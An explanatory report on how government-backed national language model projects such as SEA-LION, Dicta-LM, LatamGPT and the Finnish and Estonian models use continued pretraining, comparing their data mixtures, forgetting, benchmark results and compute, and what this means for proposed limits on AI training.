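# Continued pretraining in national language model projects, under limits on AI training

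## What is continued pretraining, and why do governments use it?

Continued pretraining means taking an existing language model and training it further on a large body of raw text, often in a language that the original developer neglected. State-backed groups in Singapore, Chile, Israel and other countries have used it to make "national" or "sovereign" models. The method matters for AI governance because some proposals would cap the training of new models and leave existing ones in use, and a national model made this way is arguably both new and existing. Its makers present it as new, but most of the computation behind it went into training someone else's model.

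### The stages of training

A language model predicts what text comes next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts; the national models discussed here have between about one billion and 120 billion of them. The model reads text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, and a component called the tokenizer does the cutting. Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer starts from random parameters ("from scratch") and feeds in trillions of tokens, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then shifts the parameters to reduce the loss

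$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the token $x_t$ that really came next had a high probability. Meta used about 15.6 trillion tokens for its Llama 3 models, according to figures that Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a white paper for governments from the Association for Computing Machinery.

Post-training is any training that comes after pretraining. A pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions badly, so developers fine-tune it, which means training it further, usually for a short time, on selected examples such as questions with good answers. Many add reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's own answers and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some developers then publish the model's parameters, also called weights. Anyone can download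 such an open-weight model, run it and train it further. The model that a later project starts from is called its base model. Developers often publish only the weights, as Lu and colleagues point out, so a team adapting a base model may not know exactly what data it was trained on.

Continued pretraining uses raw text and the loss described above, as pretraining does, but starts from the parameters of a finished model, as fine-tuning does. For example, Dicta, a research group in Jerusalem, used it to build Hebrew models. Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues (2026), in *Dicta-LM 3.0*, took three open-weight models, from Mistral, NVIDIA and Alibaba, and trained each on about 130 billion tokens, three quarters Hebrew and one quarter English. They included the English to limit catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities under new training. They then trained on another 18 billion tokens,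 with an emphasis on long documents, before fine-tuning on 1.5 million conversations, or about 2 billion tokens.

In this project, continued pretraining and fine-tuning differed mostly in the kind of text they used. The team went through the 2 billion tokens of conversations ten times, then made five passes over a second set of 3.2 billion tokens to teach step-by-step reasoning. That is about 36 billion tokens of fine-tuning, roughly a quarter of the 130 billion in continued pretraining. Both stages ran on the same cluster and used the same loss formula, except that in fine-tuning the team computed the loss only on the assistant's side of each conversation.

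The line between continued pretraining and ordinary pretraining is also unclear. The team behind AMALIA, a model for European Portuguese, changed the last pretraining phase of an existing model, EuroLLM-9B. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) lists four data sources for that phase, and three of them alone total about 101 billion tokens. The same computation could be described as the end of EuroLLM-9B's pretraining or the start of AMALIA's adaptation.

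### Why governments choose it

The plainest reason governments use continued pretraining is that it costs much less than pretraining from scratch. For the 70-billion-parameter version of SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages funded by Singapore's government, Lu and colleagues list 200 billion tokens of continued pretraining and about 76,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for one hour). Meta needed roughly 6.4 million GPU-hours for Llama 3 70B, some 84 times as many. Switzerland's Apertus, a public model of the same size pretrained from scratch, took about 6 million. At two dollars per GPU-hour, the rate implied by the published costs of two other models in the same comparison, SEA-LION's training would cost around $150,000 and Llama's $13 million. Neither sum is a full budget, because such figures often cover only the final run and leave out failed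 attempts and trials. Still, the order of magnitude fits the little other evidence there is. Chile's Latam-GPT cost $550,000, according to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026).

Even a government with enough money may not have enough text. *DCAD-2000* (2025), a collection of web text in more than 2,000 languages, has about 122 billion tokens after cleaning for 60 Arabic-script languages combined, which is under one percent of the 15 trillion Meta used for Llama 3. Projects can find more text outside web crawls. Dicta reached about 100 billion tokens for Hebrew alone by adding scanned books, broadcast transcripts and data from private companies, but that is still far less than Llama 3's total.

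Singapore's experience shows how the two constraints work together, and that a licence can matter as much as either. AI Singapore, the state-backed programme behind SEA-LION, pretrained its first small models from scratch in 2023 because it wanted to learn how and because the licence of the first Llama model forbade commercial use. By the second version, open models with more permissive licences were available, and leading developers were using far more data than a government team could legally obtain. The team switched to continued pretraining and has used it since. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes runs on two NVIDIA base models, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters.

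Governments also complain that the leading models serve their languages poorly. English made up 89.7 percent of the training data of a Llama model from 2023, as *Open Generative Large Language Models for Galician* (2024) notes. Tokenizers add a cost of their own, because a tokenizer that its developers fitted mainly to English cuts other languages into more pieces, and providers charge by the piece. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, measured this by dividing the number of tokens a text takes in some language by the number it takes in English, using 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. With OpenAI's 2024 tokenizer the ratio was 6.8 for Amharic and 3.1 for Yorùbá. (Câmara runs a company that is developing a competing design, though anyone can repeat the count.)

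This complaint is becoming weaker for some languages. In the same measurements, Hindi's figure fell from 5.4 with OpenAI's 2023 tokenizer to 1.5 with its successor. Ukraine's digital ministry has also launched an official ranking of models by their command of Ukrainian. At launch, the leaders included both Gemma 4, a general-purpose Google model, and models that developers had adapted to Ukrainian, according to InternetUA's *Мінцифри сформувало рейтинг ШІ за знанням української мови* (2026). A government concerned only with language quality might now do well to wait for the next open model release.

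Control remains a reason to build a national model even when foreign models are better. A state that holds the weights can run the model on its own machines, keep citizens' data in the country, and continue using the model if a supplier raises prices or withdraws. Ukraine's entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *National Large Language Model* (2026), lists storing and processing confidential data inside the country as a goal, and military technology among the uses. Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues (2025), in *Sovereign Large Language Models*, a survey by Ukrainian researchers, found the same motive in Bulgaria, where the founder of the institute behind the national model BgGPT stressed domestic data storage. More recently, after the US government blocked access to Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic, the main reaction abroad was concern about an American "kill switch",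 according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*.

Continued pretraining only partly addresses that fear. Nobody can switch off a model that a ministry has already downloaded, but the ministry will get a newer base model only if a foreign company chooses to publish one. Some governments therefore pretrain from scratch. The Swiss team also did so because it wanted to respect the rights of data owners from the beginning, which is hard when building on a model whose training data are secret. It also had a new public supercomputer with 11,000 suitable chips, which few countries have.

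### How common the practice is

The fullest count comes from an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) breaks down the 50 model projects in the index as of January 2026. Of the 40 that disclosed their approach, 17 were training models from scratch, 19 were building on open-weight models, and 4 were doing both. The 23 projects that used open-weight models named 36 base models between them, since several used more than one. Llama accounted for 14 of the 36, Mistral's models for 7, Google's Gemma for 6 and Alibaba's Qwen for 5.

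The index has grown since then. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, with data to June 2026, counts about 63 model projects. Of these, 21 are from scratch and only 25 identify a base. Llama appears in 14 of those 25 projects, but the earlier figure of 14 in 36 was a share of bases, so the two figures don't show a rise. From-scratch work is growing quickly, but its current share of model projects is unclear. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) puts it at "about 40 percent", while 21 of 63 is a third. Perhaps the higher figure leaves out some projects that don't disclose their method.

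None of these totals shows how many projects ran continued pretraining. The methodology for CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes the label "Continued pretraining + fine-tuned" for projects that describe additional training on raw text. But researchers apply the labels in a fixed order, and a project that mentions reinforcement learning is labeled "Fine-tuned + reinforcement learning" first. Dicta-LM 3.0 would get that label despite its training on 130 billion tokens of raw text. In its published summaries, CNAS writes that most countries "fine-tune" open models. Lu and colleagues also classify continued pretraining as "tuning", one of two ways to "build" a model. Policymakers therefore often see continued pretraining described as fine-tuning, which would be a problem if a treaty permitted one and prohibited the other.

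The projects' sponsors also vary. In Ukraine, the telecom operator Kyivstar is paying for the national model and will hand it to the state, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model*. The government planned a test version for spring 2026, but InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026) reports that it is now due at the end of 2026, with public access in January 2027. The team is still gathering text from about 90 institutions.

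| Project | Base model | Who pays or supports | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION, Singapore | Llama 70B (version 3); NVIDIA Nemotron 3 (version 4.8) | Singapore's government | Lu and colleagues; *SEA-LION-v4.8* |
| Latam-GPT, Chile | Llama 3.1, 70B | Chile's National Center of Artificial Intelligence; Development Bank of Latin America | IntelliNews |
| Siaivo, Ukraine | Gemma 3 | Kyivstar, for the state | Digital State UA; InternetUA |
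| Dicta-LM 3.0, Israel | Mistral Small 3.1; Nemotron Nano V2; Qwen3 1.7B | NVIDIA (computing); help from Israel's national programme for Hebrew and Arabic language technology | Shmidman and colleagues |
| BgGPT, Bulgaria | Mistral models | Bulgaria's government | Chavez; Bondarenko and colleagues |

Projects that adapt another developer's model appear to use "hundreds of billions of tokens" at most, though people often give that figure for these runs. Of four such projects, *Latxa* (2024), a set of Basque models built on Llama 2, used 10 billion tokens, AMALIA and Dicta-LM used somewhat more than 100 billion each, and SEA-LION used the most, at 200 billion. This is a small sample, and projects that publish their token counts may not resemble those that don't. Developers who continue training their own models use far more tokens, and this is also called continued pretraining. Lu and colleagues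 list 2 trillion tokens of it for Falcon 3, from a state-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates, and 7.5 trillion for MiniMax-M1, from a Chinese company.

No international agreement that caps AI training is in force. If states agreed to stop new training but allow people to keep using and adjusting existing models, they would have to decide whether continued pretraining counts as training or adjustment. Singapore's run on Llama looks like an adjustment because it began from public parameters and took about one percent of the computation Meta had already used. It also looks like training because it used the same loss and the same kind of data, and produced a new model. A treaty that allowed continued pretraining as a category would permit MiniMax's run on 7.5 trillion tokens as well as the Basque project's on 10 billion. A ban on the whole category would include the Basque project and,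 if it came into force soon, could stop Ukraine's model before release.

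## What does continued pretraining change in a model?

Continued pretraining usually makes a model better at whatever the new text contains, and often makes it worse at something else. It can change every parameter, so its effects can extend beyond the language a government wants the model to handle better. National projects that used this method, some of them on the same base model, have seen anything from a large loss of general ability to a slight gain. The outcome seems to depend mostly on the base model and on what other text the team mixes in with the local language.

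### The steps of a run

A project starts by choosing a base model, and two teams found that a model with stronger English ended up better in the local language. *Continued Pretraining* (Zosa, Luoma and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chipmaker AMD, working with the University of Turku, made Poro 2, a pair of Finnish models built on Llama 3.1. In their early experiments, a base model's ability in English was the best predictor of how well it would later do in Finnish. In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) adapted two models of about 8 billion parameters to Estonian: Llama 3.1 8B and the small version of Switzerland's Apertus. Apertus started at 63.6 percent on Estonian tests and Llama at 54.0, but Apertus finished 1.5 points behind. So a government that wants the best model in its own language has a reason to start from the strongest general model it can download, even if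 another model starts out better in that language.

The team then decides whether to change the tokenizer. A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of text pieces, and the model stores a learned list of numbers for each piece. If a team adds whole Finnish words to the vocabulary, the model can process Finnish in fewer steps, but the team must give the new pieces starting numbers and train them. The new pieces add few parameters relative to the model's size. For example, the 15-billion-parameter NVIDIA model in *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues, 2024) stores two lists of 6,144 numbers per piece, one for input and one for output, so 10,000 new pieces would add about 123 million parameters, less than one percent. The Finnish team kept Llama's tokenizer, which it considered inefficient for Finnish but good enough.

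Next comes the mixture of text, which largely decides how much of the base model's earlier ability survives. At each training step, the software moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss on the new text, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$. To a first approximation, the loss on the old kind of text then changes by

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}},$$

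where $\nabla L$ is the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the model improves on both kinds of text. If they conflict, it gets worse on the old kind, and because the training loss covers only new text, nothing corrects for this. That is catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing in text like the original training data so that the loss covers both.

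Teams often have to guess what to replay, because the base model's developer hasn't published its training data. The Estonian team approximated Llama's training mixture from Meta's description of it. Estonian made up less than a quarter of the team's main mixture, which had 8.6 billion tokens of Estonian, 6.9 billion of English, 3.3 billion of code, 9.5 billion of mathematics and 7.4 billion of text with instructions and answers.

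The Finnish team found its mixture by trial and error. It first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50 billion tokens that were 70 percent Finnish, 25 percent English, 4 percent code and 1 percent translated sentence pairs. Finnish scores rose by about 6 points and English scores fell by about 10, with the worst losses in mathematics. When the team replaced the code with the same amount of mathematical text, the model retained much more of its mathematical ability in English and did better at mathematics in Finnish, although the added text was mostly English. The final mixture was 30 percent Finnish, 30 percent English, 30 percent code and 10 percent mathematics.

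Both teams also tried repeating the local text, with little success. Training on it three times instead of once raised the Estonian average from 69.5 to 70.5 but lowered the English average from 75.4 to 74.4. In the Finnish project, extra passes steadily lowered English scores without reliably improving Finnish ones. Because repetition helped little, the amount of local text puts a rough limit on how long a language run needs to be. If a team uses that text once, at a fixed share of the mixture, the run's total tokens equal the local tokens divided by that share. Finland's 50 billion tokens of local text, at 30 percent of the mixture, gave a total of 165 billion.

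The learning rate is the next choice. Developers lower it towards the end of pretraining, and a team that continues the training has to decide whether to raise it again. A higher rate lets the model learn more from the new text but disturbs more of what is already there. Many teams then lower it along a cosine curve,

$$\eta(s) = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})(1+\cos \pi s),$$

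where $s$ runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

Teams disagree about the starting learning rate. At NVIDIA, Parmar and colleagues got the best scores by starting from the low rate at which pretraining had ended, $4.5\times10^{-5}$, and every schedule they tried that warmed the rate up did worse. The Finnish team got its best scores for its 8B model by raising the rate to $3\times10^{-4}$, the highest value it tested. The Estonian team used $5\times10^{-5}$ on the same base model, a sixth of the Finnish rate. The rates may differ partly because NVIDIA reused mostly text its model had already seen, whereas a new language requires larger changes. The Estonian team also chose its rate by the loss on held-out text, while the Finnish team used test scores, and the best rate can differ between these measures.

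Some teams finish by training on better or more specialised text. Parmar and colleagues tested this by training their model on 300 billion more tokens in several ways and averaging its accuracy on four tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and code. The average started at 48.9. It rose to 51.5 when they continued with the original mixture, to 53.4 when they included questions and answers throughout, and to 54.3 when they kept the questions and answers for the last 50 billion tokens. They hypothesised that unfamiliar text can destabilise training at high learning rates, but less so once the rate has dropped. After further adjustments, they reached 56.1 by switching mixtures when the rate had fallen to a fifth of its starting value. Much of the improvement came from a question-answer set of only 2.8 billion tokens.

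This final phase is optional. The Finnish team used a single mixture throughout, and the Estonian team put its most carefully selected text at the beginning, in a warm-up of roughly 12 billion tokens meant to make the change of data less abrupt.

After continued pretraining, a team fine-tunes its model on instructions and conversations. The Estonian team used 766,000 examples, mostly in English. The Finnish team used 1.4 million, and generated most of the answers with one of Meta's Llama models. Both teams then used pairs of answers to train their models to favour the better answer in each pair.

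The Estonian team also used a shortcut that requires no training. Meta publishes Llama 3.1 8B both as a base model and as an "Instruct" model, which it has already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The difference between the two sets of parameters is called a chat vector, and the team added half of it to its own model:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Estonian}} + 0.5\,(\theta_{\text{Instruct}} - \theta_{\text{Base}}).$$

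This raised the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics in English, from 72.0 to 77.3, about the same as Meta's own Instruct model. Its score for following instructions in Estonian rose from 51.7 to 61.4. Its score did not improve on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and it stayed 16 points behind Meta's model. A national model can therefore add some abilities from the base developer's fine-tuning to those from its pretraining, using almost no extra compute.

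### LatamGPT

The plan for Chile's LatamGPT included most of these steps, but the released model does worse on general tests than Meta's own version of the same base. Omar Florez, who leads its pretraining, set out the plan in *Latam GPT* (2026), his slides for the Digital & AI Summit Lima. The team would train Llama 3.1 70B on 240 billion tokens of a "general blend", then on 60 billion tokens of high-quality and question-answer text. The 300 billion tokens together are about two percent of the text Meta had used.

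Florez justified this by saying that names, institutions and dialect words from Latin America are rare in ordinary web crawls, and that a model learns little from words that seldom appear in its training data. The team collected text from universities, national libraries and congresses, including many sources that no one had crawled before. It also planned to use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, to decide the order of the training data. The project publishes its models on Hugging Face's *LatamGPT* page, including a small one for estimating perplexity.

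The plan closely follows NVIDIA's recipe. Florez even listed a 9 to 16 percent gain in average accuracy from continued pretraining, which seems to come from NVIDIA's experiments rather than from LatamGPT. Parmar and colleagues reported a gain of 9 percent over a model that continued on its original mixture, and 16 percent over the original model after a trillion further tokens. Two differences between the projects could matter. NVIDIA had its model's original training data and mostly used that, while the Chilean team had no access to Meta's. The Chilean team also planned to switch mixtures later, after 80 percent of the tokens. On NVIDIA's cosine curve, the learning rate would by then be about a tenth of its starting value, and in NVIDIA's tests a switch at a tenth gave 55.0 instead of 56.1. That loss would be small compared with LatamGPT's later results.

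The team knew about forgetting and tested ways to limit it. Florez showed trials at learning rates of $10^{-4}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$, in which the team tracked accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The highest rate is close to the $1.5\times10^{-4}$ that he gave for Llama's original pretraining. At the two lower rates the team also replayed scientific and technical text, so the trials can't separate the effect of a lower rate from that of replay. A model trained at a very low rate barely changes, so it forgets little but also learns little.

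As an example of catastrophic forgetting, Florez showed MMLU accuracy falling from 73 to 63 percent. He didn't tie the lower figure to the released version, so the drop is better read as a sign of how much this kind of run can lose than as the finished model's result. It is also unclear where the 73 percent comes from, because the Finnish team measured 78.6 percent for Llama 3.1 70B on the same test. Florez's figure might come from a different test set-up or from a checkpoint partway through training.

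The LatamGPT project released its model's weights on June 1, 2026, without test scores, so the language-model researcher Vladimir Araujo ran his own tests and reported the results in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* (2026). He compared LatamGPT with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and two newer, smaller models from Google and Alibaba, all of which their developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. All the questions were in Spanish. He used standard open tests for general ability and the LatamGPT project's own question sets, CHOCLO and Trueque, for regional knowledge. He had another model, gpt-5.4-mini, judge whether each answer to the regional questions matched the reference answer.

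| Test | Questions | LatamGPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-ProX (reasoning and knowledge) | 11,759 | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 250 | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional reasoning) | 168 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 2,742 | 51.2 | 50.4 | set aside | 52.0 |
| CHOCLO (regional knowledge) | 104,847 | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
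| Trueque (regional knowledge) | 500 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |

(Araujo set aside Gemma's HeadQA score of 21, which was below chance and probably an error in the test.)

The regional gains are small. LatamGPT's lead over Llama on CHOCLO is 1.9 points, or about 2,000 questions. With so many questions, chance is an unlikely explanation, but a judge slightly biased toward one style of answer could produce a gap of that size, and Araujo used only one judge. On Trueque the lead is 2.6 points, or 13 questions out of 500, which could easily be chance, and Gemma beat both models there with less than half their parameters. The losses are harder to dismiss. A 16-point loss on almost 12,000 questions is large. The mathematics test has only 250 questions, but LatamGPT got 25 fewer right.

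It is less clear how much of the loss comes from continued pretraining. Araujo ran nearly every test only once, and he compared LatamGPT with Meta's Instruct version, although LatamGPT started from the base version. The gap between their scores therefore combines two differences, because LatamGPT had extra pretraining on regional text and was fine-tuned by the Chilean team instead of Meta. In *Local Knowledge at a Price*, another version of his article with the same scores, Araujo calls the Instruct version LatamGPT's "base", which makes the gap look like a direct measurement of what continued pretraining destroyed. Separating the two effects would require testing LatamGPT before its instruction tuning, but as of July 2026 the project had published only the fine-tuned model.

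Araujo thinks forgetting is the most likely reason LatamGPT ended up far below Llama on MMLU. Meta's instruction tuning raised Llama 3.1 70B from 79.3 to 83.6, so he would expect LatamGPT's tuning to have helped a little too. But this assumes that the two teams' tuning was similarly good. The Estonian project shows how a difference in tuning can widen the gap between models. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, continued pretraining lowered Llama 3.1 8B from 64.9 to 62.7, a loss of 2.2 points. After each developer's own instruction tuning, the Estonian model scored 63.9 (without the chat vector) and Meta's scored 69.6, a gap of 5.7 points. The gap grew mostly because Meta's tuning helped its model more, though the comparison is approximate because the team scored base and tuned models by different methods. LatamGPT's tuning may also have had faults, as its Hugging Face page has a bug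 report about the model repeating the word "assistant" in a loop.

Forgetting probably still explains much of the gap, because sixteen points is far more than the Estonian tuning accounts for, and the team saw a ten-point fall in its own work. But nobody has published results that compare LatamGPT before and after continued pretraining alone.

### Why the Estonian and Finnish models lost less

The Estonian and Finnish teams did publish such tests. The averages below are all from before instruction tuning. The teams used different tests, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

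| Model | Base | Tokens | Local language, before and after | English, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EstLLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.9 billion | 54.0 → 69.5 | 76.9 → 75.4 |
| EstLLM | Apertus 8B | 48.8 billion | 63.6 → 68.0 | 72.9 → 74.4 |
| Poro 2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 165 billion | 39.2 → 50.0 | 67.0 → 61.5 |
| Poro 2 | Llama 3.1 70B | 165 billion | 60.3 → 64.2 | 73.3 → 73.8 |

All four models improved clearly in the local language, and three of them kept or nearly kept their English scores. The last row is the most useful for understanding LatamGPT because the Finnish team started from the same base model, Llama 3.1 70B. The Finnish model's MMLU score barely changed, going from 78.6 to 78.2.

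The learning rate can't explain the difference on its own, because the Finnish team trained its 70B model at a peak rate of $1.5\times10^{-4}$, as high as the rate in Llama's original pretraining and higher than any in LatamGPT's trials. The data mixture is a better candidate. Seventy percent of the Finnish mixture was English, code and mathematics, but LatamGPT's mixture is harder to establish. Florez's "general blend" suggests a good deal of text like Meta's, while Araujo describes the whole run as roughly 230 billion words of regional text, which would be about all of the 300 billion tokens. If his description is right, LatamGPT had little replay and trained for almost twice as long as Poro 2, which would be enough reason to expect a substantial loss.

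Larger models also lost less of their existing ability. With the same mixture, the Finnish 8B model fell from 78.0 to 54.8 on GSM8K in English, while the 70B model stayed at 81. In earlier runs without any mathematical text, Zosa and colleagues also found that the small model lost much more than the large one. They suggest that larger models can absorb new training with less damage to other abilities. LatamGPT is also large but still did badly on general tests, which again suggests that the data or the instruction tuning was responsible.

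These successes look a little better than they are, because average scores don't reflect skills that weren't tested. If the Finnish team had left mathematics out of its English tests, the 8B model's average would have fallen by about 1 point instead of 5.5. The Estonian team did leave mathematics out when it compared models before instruction tuning. It tested only reading comprehension, common sense and general knowledge, so it could have missed a decline in mathematics or code at that stage. After instruction tuning, but before the team added the chat vector, its Llama-based model scored 5 points lower than Meta's on school mathematics.

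Replay also doesn't always preserve the abilities it covers. Almost a third of the Finnish mixture was code, but the 70B model's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, fell from 57.3 to 48.8. The team thinks its code differed in quality or composition from Meta's. A group that doesn't know what data a base model was trained on can only approximately preserve the model's abilities.

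The other text may improve performance in the target language as well as protect old abilities. The Estonian team also trained Llama 3.1 8B on its Estonian corpus alone, and the average on seven Estonian tests rose from 54.1 to 62.2. With the full mixture, the average was 68.2. So adding English, code, mathematics and instructions seems to have made the model better at Estonian tasks, probably because many of them require reasoning as well as grammar. But the full run was also more than five times as long, and Dorkin and colleagues warn that they can't separate the two effects. In a blind comparison by 74 Estonian-speaking students, neither version was significantly better overall, though the students found the mixed version better at following a series of instructions.

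### Can continued pretraining raise general ability?

One national-language run in the table above improved the model's general ability, which the team had wanted to preserve. When the Estonian team trained Apertus, the model's English average rose by 1.5 points and its MMLU-Redux score rose from 59.8 to 62.5. Llama's scores fell after training on nearly the same data. Apertus was weaker in English than Llama, so it probably had more to learn from the English, mathematical and instruction text.

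NVIDIA's experiments show what happens when general ability is the aim. Parmar and colleagues began with a model that had already trained on 8 trillion tokens. A further 300 billion, less than 4 percent of that, raised its four-test average from 48.9 to 56.1. MMLU rose from 59.3 to 63.8, which is less than the average, so the other tests must have risen by about 8 points each. Since the model already scored 80 on common sense, most of this was probably in mathematics and code, where it had been weak. The gains slowed quickly:

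| Further tokens | MMLU | Four-test average |
|---|---|---|
| none | 59.3 | 48.9 |
| 100 billion | 63.0 | 55.0 |
| 300 billion | 63.8 | 56.1 |
| 1 trillion | 65.3 | 56.8 |

The first 100 billion tokens produced about three quarters of the improvement that a trillion did. The paper attributes the slowdown to the longer runs mostly repeating documents the model had already seen. Replacing part of the data with documents that resembled the paper's question-answer set raised the trillion-token result to 57.9, so better data selection could still help.

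Other projects may not get the same gains, for two reasons. NVIDIA still had the original training data, which most projects that adapt open models lack. Some of the improvement may also come from practice at answering questions, since the added text was in question-answer form and, according to the paper, such text helps a model extract knowledge it already has. Users would still benefit in that case, but the run would have partly revealed abilities that the model had gained earlier.

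The American company Cursor, which makes software for programmers, provides a stronger but narrower case. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company turned Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, into a specialised coding model. Cursor first ran continued pretraining on text that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

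On CursorBench, Cursor's own test, the score rose from 36.0 for Kimi to 61.3 for Composer 2. That put Composer 2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (58.2) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9), both leading models at the time. The gains on public tests were smaller. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7, or from 50.8 if we use the figure from Kimi's developer. On a multilingual test of fixing software bugs, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Cursor measured 65.1 for Kimi, but Kimi's developer had reported 73.0, which would mean almost no improvement. Much of the CursorBench gain probably reflects training for the kind of work Cursor's engineers do, as the company intended.

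These scores come from both stages together, but another experiment suggests that continued pretraining contributed. Cursor trained a smaller Qwen model on three different amounts of code, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after continued pretraining also scored higher in reinforcement learning. A test taken right after continued pretraining may therefore understate how much it helps, because it also prepares the model for reinforcement learning. Cursor ignored tests of agentic coding when it chose its base model, reasoning that reinforcement learning can change those abilities drastically.

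Other developers have used continued pretraining for similar purposes on a larger scale. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report for a model called ROME, describes a first stage of about 500 billion tokens meant to build coding and reasoning ability, with tasks such as finding and repairing bugs. This stage used more text than LatamGPT did, but the same next-token objective. It would be hard to tell from the training method and rough token count alone which of the two was a language project.

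Knowing the purpose of a run helps predict where the model will improve. The Estonian, Finnish and coding projects all made clear gains in their target areas, and LatamGPT made small ones. Purpose is much less useful for predicting changes in general ability, which varied even among the language projects. On versions of MMLU, the Estonian run lowered Llama's score by 2 points and raised Apertus's by almost 3, the Finnish run left Llama 70B's score unchanged, and a LatamGPT trial apparently lost 10 points. Purpose is also a poor guide to the data, since most of the text in the Estonian and Finnish mixtures was in neither language and came from the same broad categories that NVIDIA used to improve its model's general ability.

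The choice of base model may matter more than the continued pretraining itself. Gemma 4 31B scored 82.9 on Araujo's Spanish reasoning test, 37 points above LatamGPT. LatamGPT scored 16 points below Meta's own version of its base model. If a government repeated LatamGPT's run on Gemma and fell equally short of Google's own version, its model would still score about 67, higher than Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

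## How much computation do these runs use?

Most language runs use at most about two percent of the computation that went into training their base model. LatamGPT's run took about $1.3\times10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that laws and proposals count to measure training. A much larger run, for Colosseum 355B from the Italian company Domyn, took over thirty times as much as LatamGPT's, or almost a quarter of the computation used to train its base model. These figures are estimates from each model's size and token count, because developers rarely publish a measured total.

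### Where the estimate comes from

The usual estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens.

The 6 comes from matrix multiplication. Almost all of a language model's parameters sit in matrices, and a layer with matrix $W$ turns its input $x$ into an output $y$. During training, the chips do three multiplications with each matrix:

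$$y = Wx, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = W^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,x^{\top}.$$

For each weight matrix $W$, training uses three matrix multiplications. The first is used to produce the model's prediction, the second carries the error back to the previous layer, and the third gives the gradient that the software uses to change $W$. Each takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token, so together they take 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Updating the parameters adds very little computation because it happens only once per batch, which is often millions of tokens.

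This derivation doesn't depend on where the parameters came from, so each training token takes the same amount of computation whether the model started from random numbers or from Llama.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. Attention takes more computation when the training texts are longer. For Colosseum, which has 100 layers, each passing on 18,432 numbers per token, attention would add 8 or 9 percent to the estimate at the longest text length used.

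NVIDIA has published enough about one of its models to test the estimate. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA used 6,144 H100 chips for most of the training run, and they processed 2,304 sequences of 4,096 tokens in each 8-second step. The formula gives $1.9\times10^{19}$ FLOP per step, which is just under 40 percent of what the chips could do in that time at their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second each. NVIDIA reported 41 percent, so the formula comes within a few percent of the company's own figure.

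### Run A: LatamGPT

LatamGPT's continued pretraining is the first of three runs used as reference points from here on. With 70 billion parameters and 300 billion planned tokens, Run A comes to

$$6 \times (70\times10^{9}) \times (300\times10^{9}) = 1.26\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

A copy of the project's model card on Hugging Face lists about 297 billion tokens for the final dataset, and using that figure changes the result by one percent. Meta (2024) reports in its model card that it trained the base model, Llama 3.1 70B, on more than 15 trillion tokens. Training the base model therefore took at least $6.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP, and the Chilean run added about 2 percent.

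Omar Florez used the same formula in his slides for the Digital & AI Summit Lima and got the same total, but the time he gave for the run is almost certainly too short. He estimated six days on 128 of NVIDIA's H200 chips, which would require each chip to do $1.9\times10^{15}$ operations a second. The H200 has the same peak speeds as the H100, about $0.99\times10^{15}$ with 16-bit numbers and $1.98\times10^{15}$ with less precise 8-bit numbers. The chips would therefore have to run at 96 percent of their 8-bit peak throughout, and training runs normally reach well under half of the peak.

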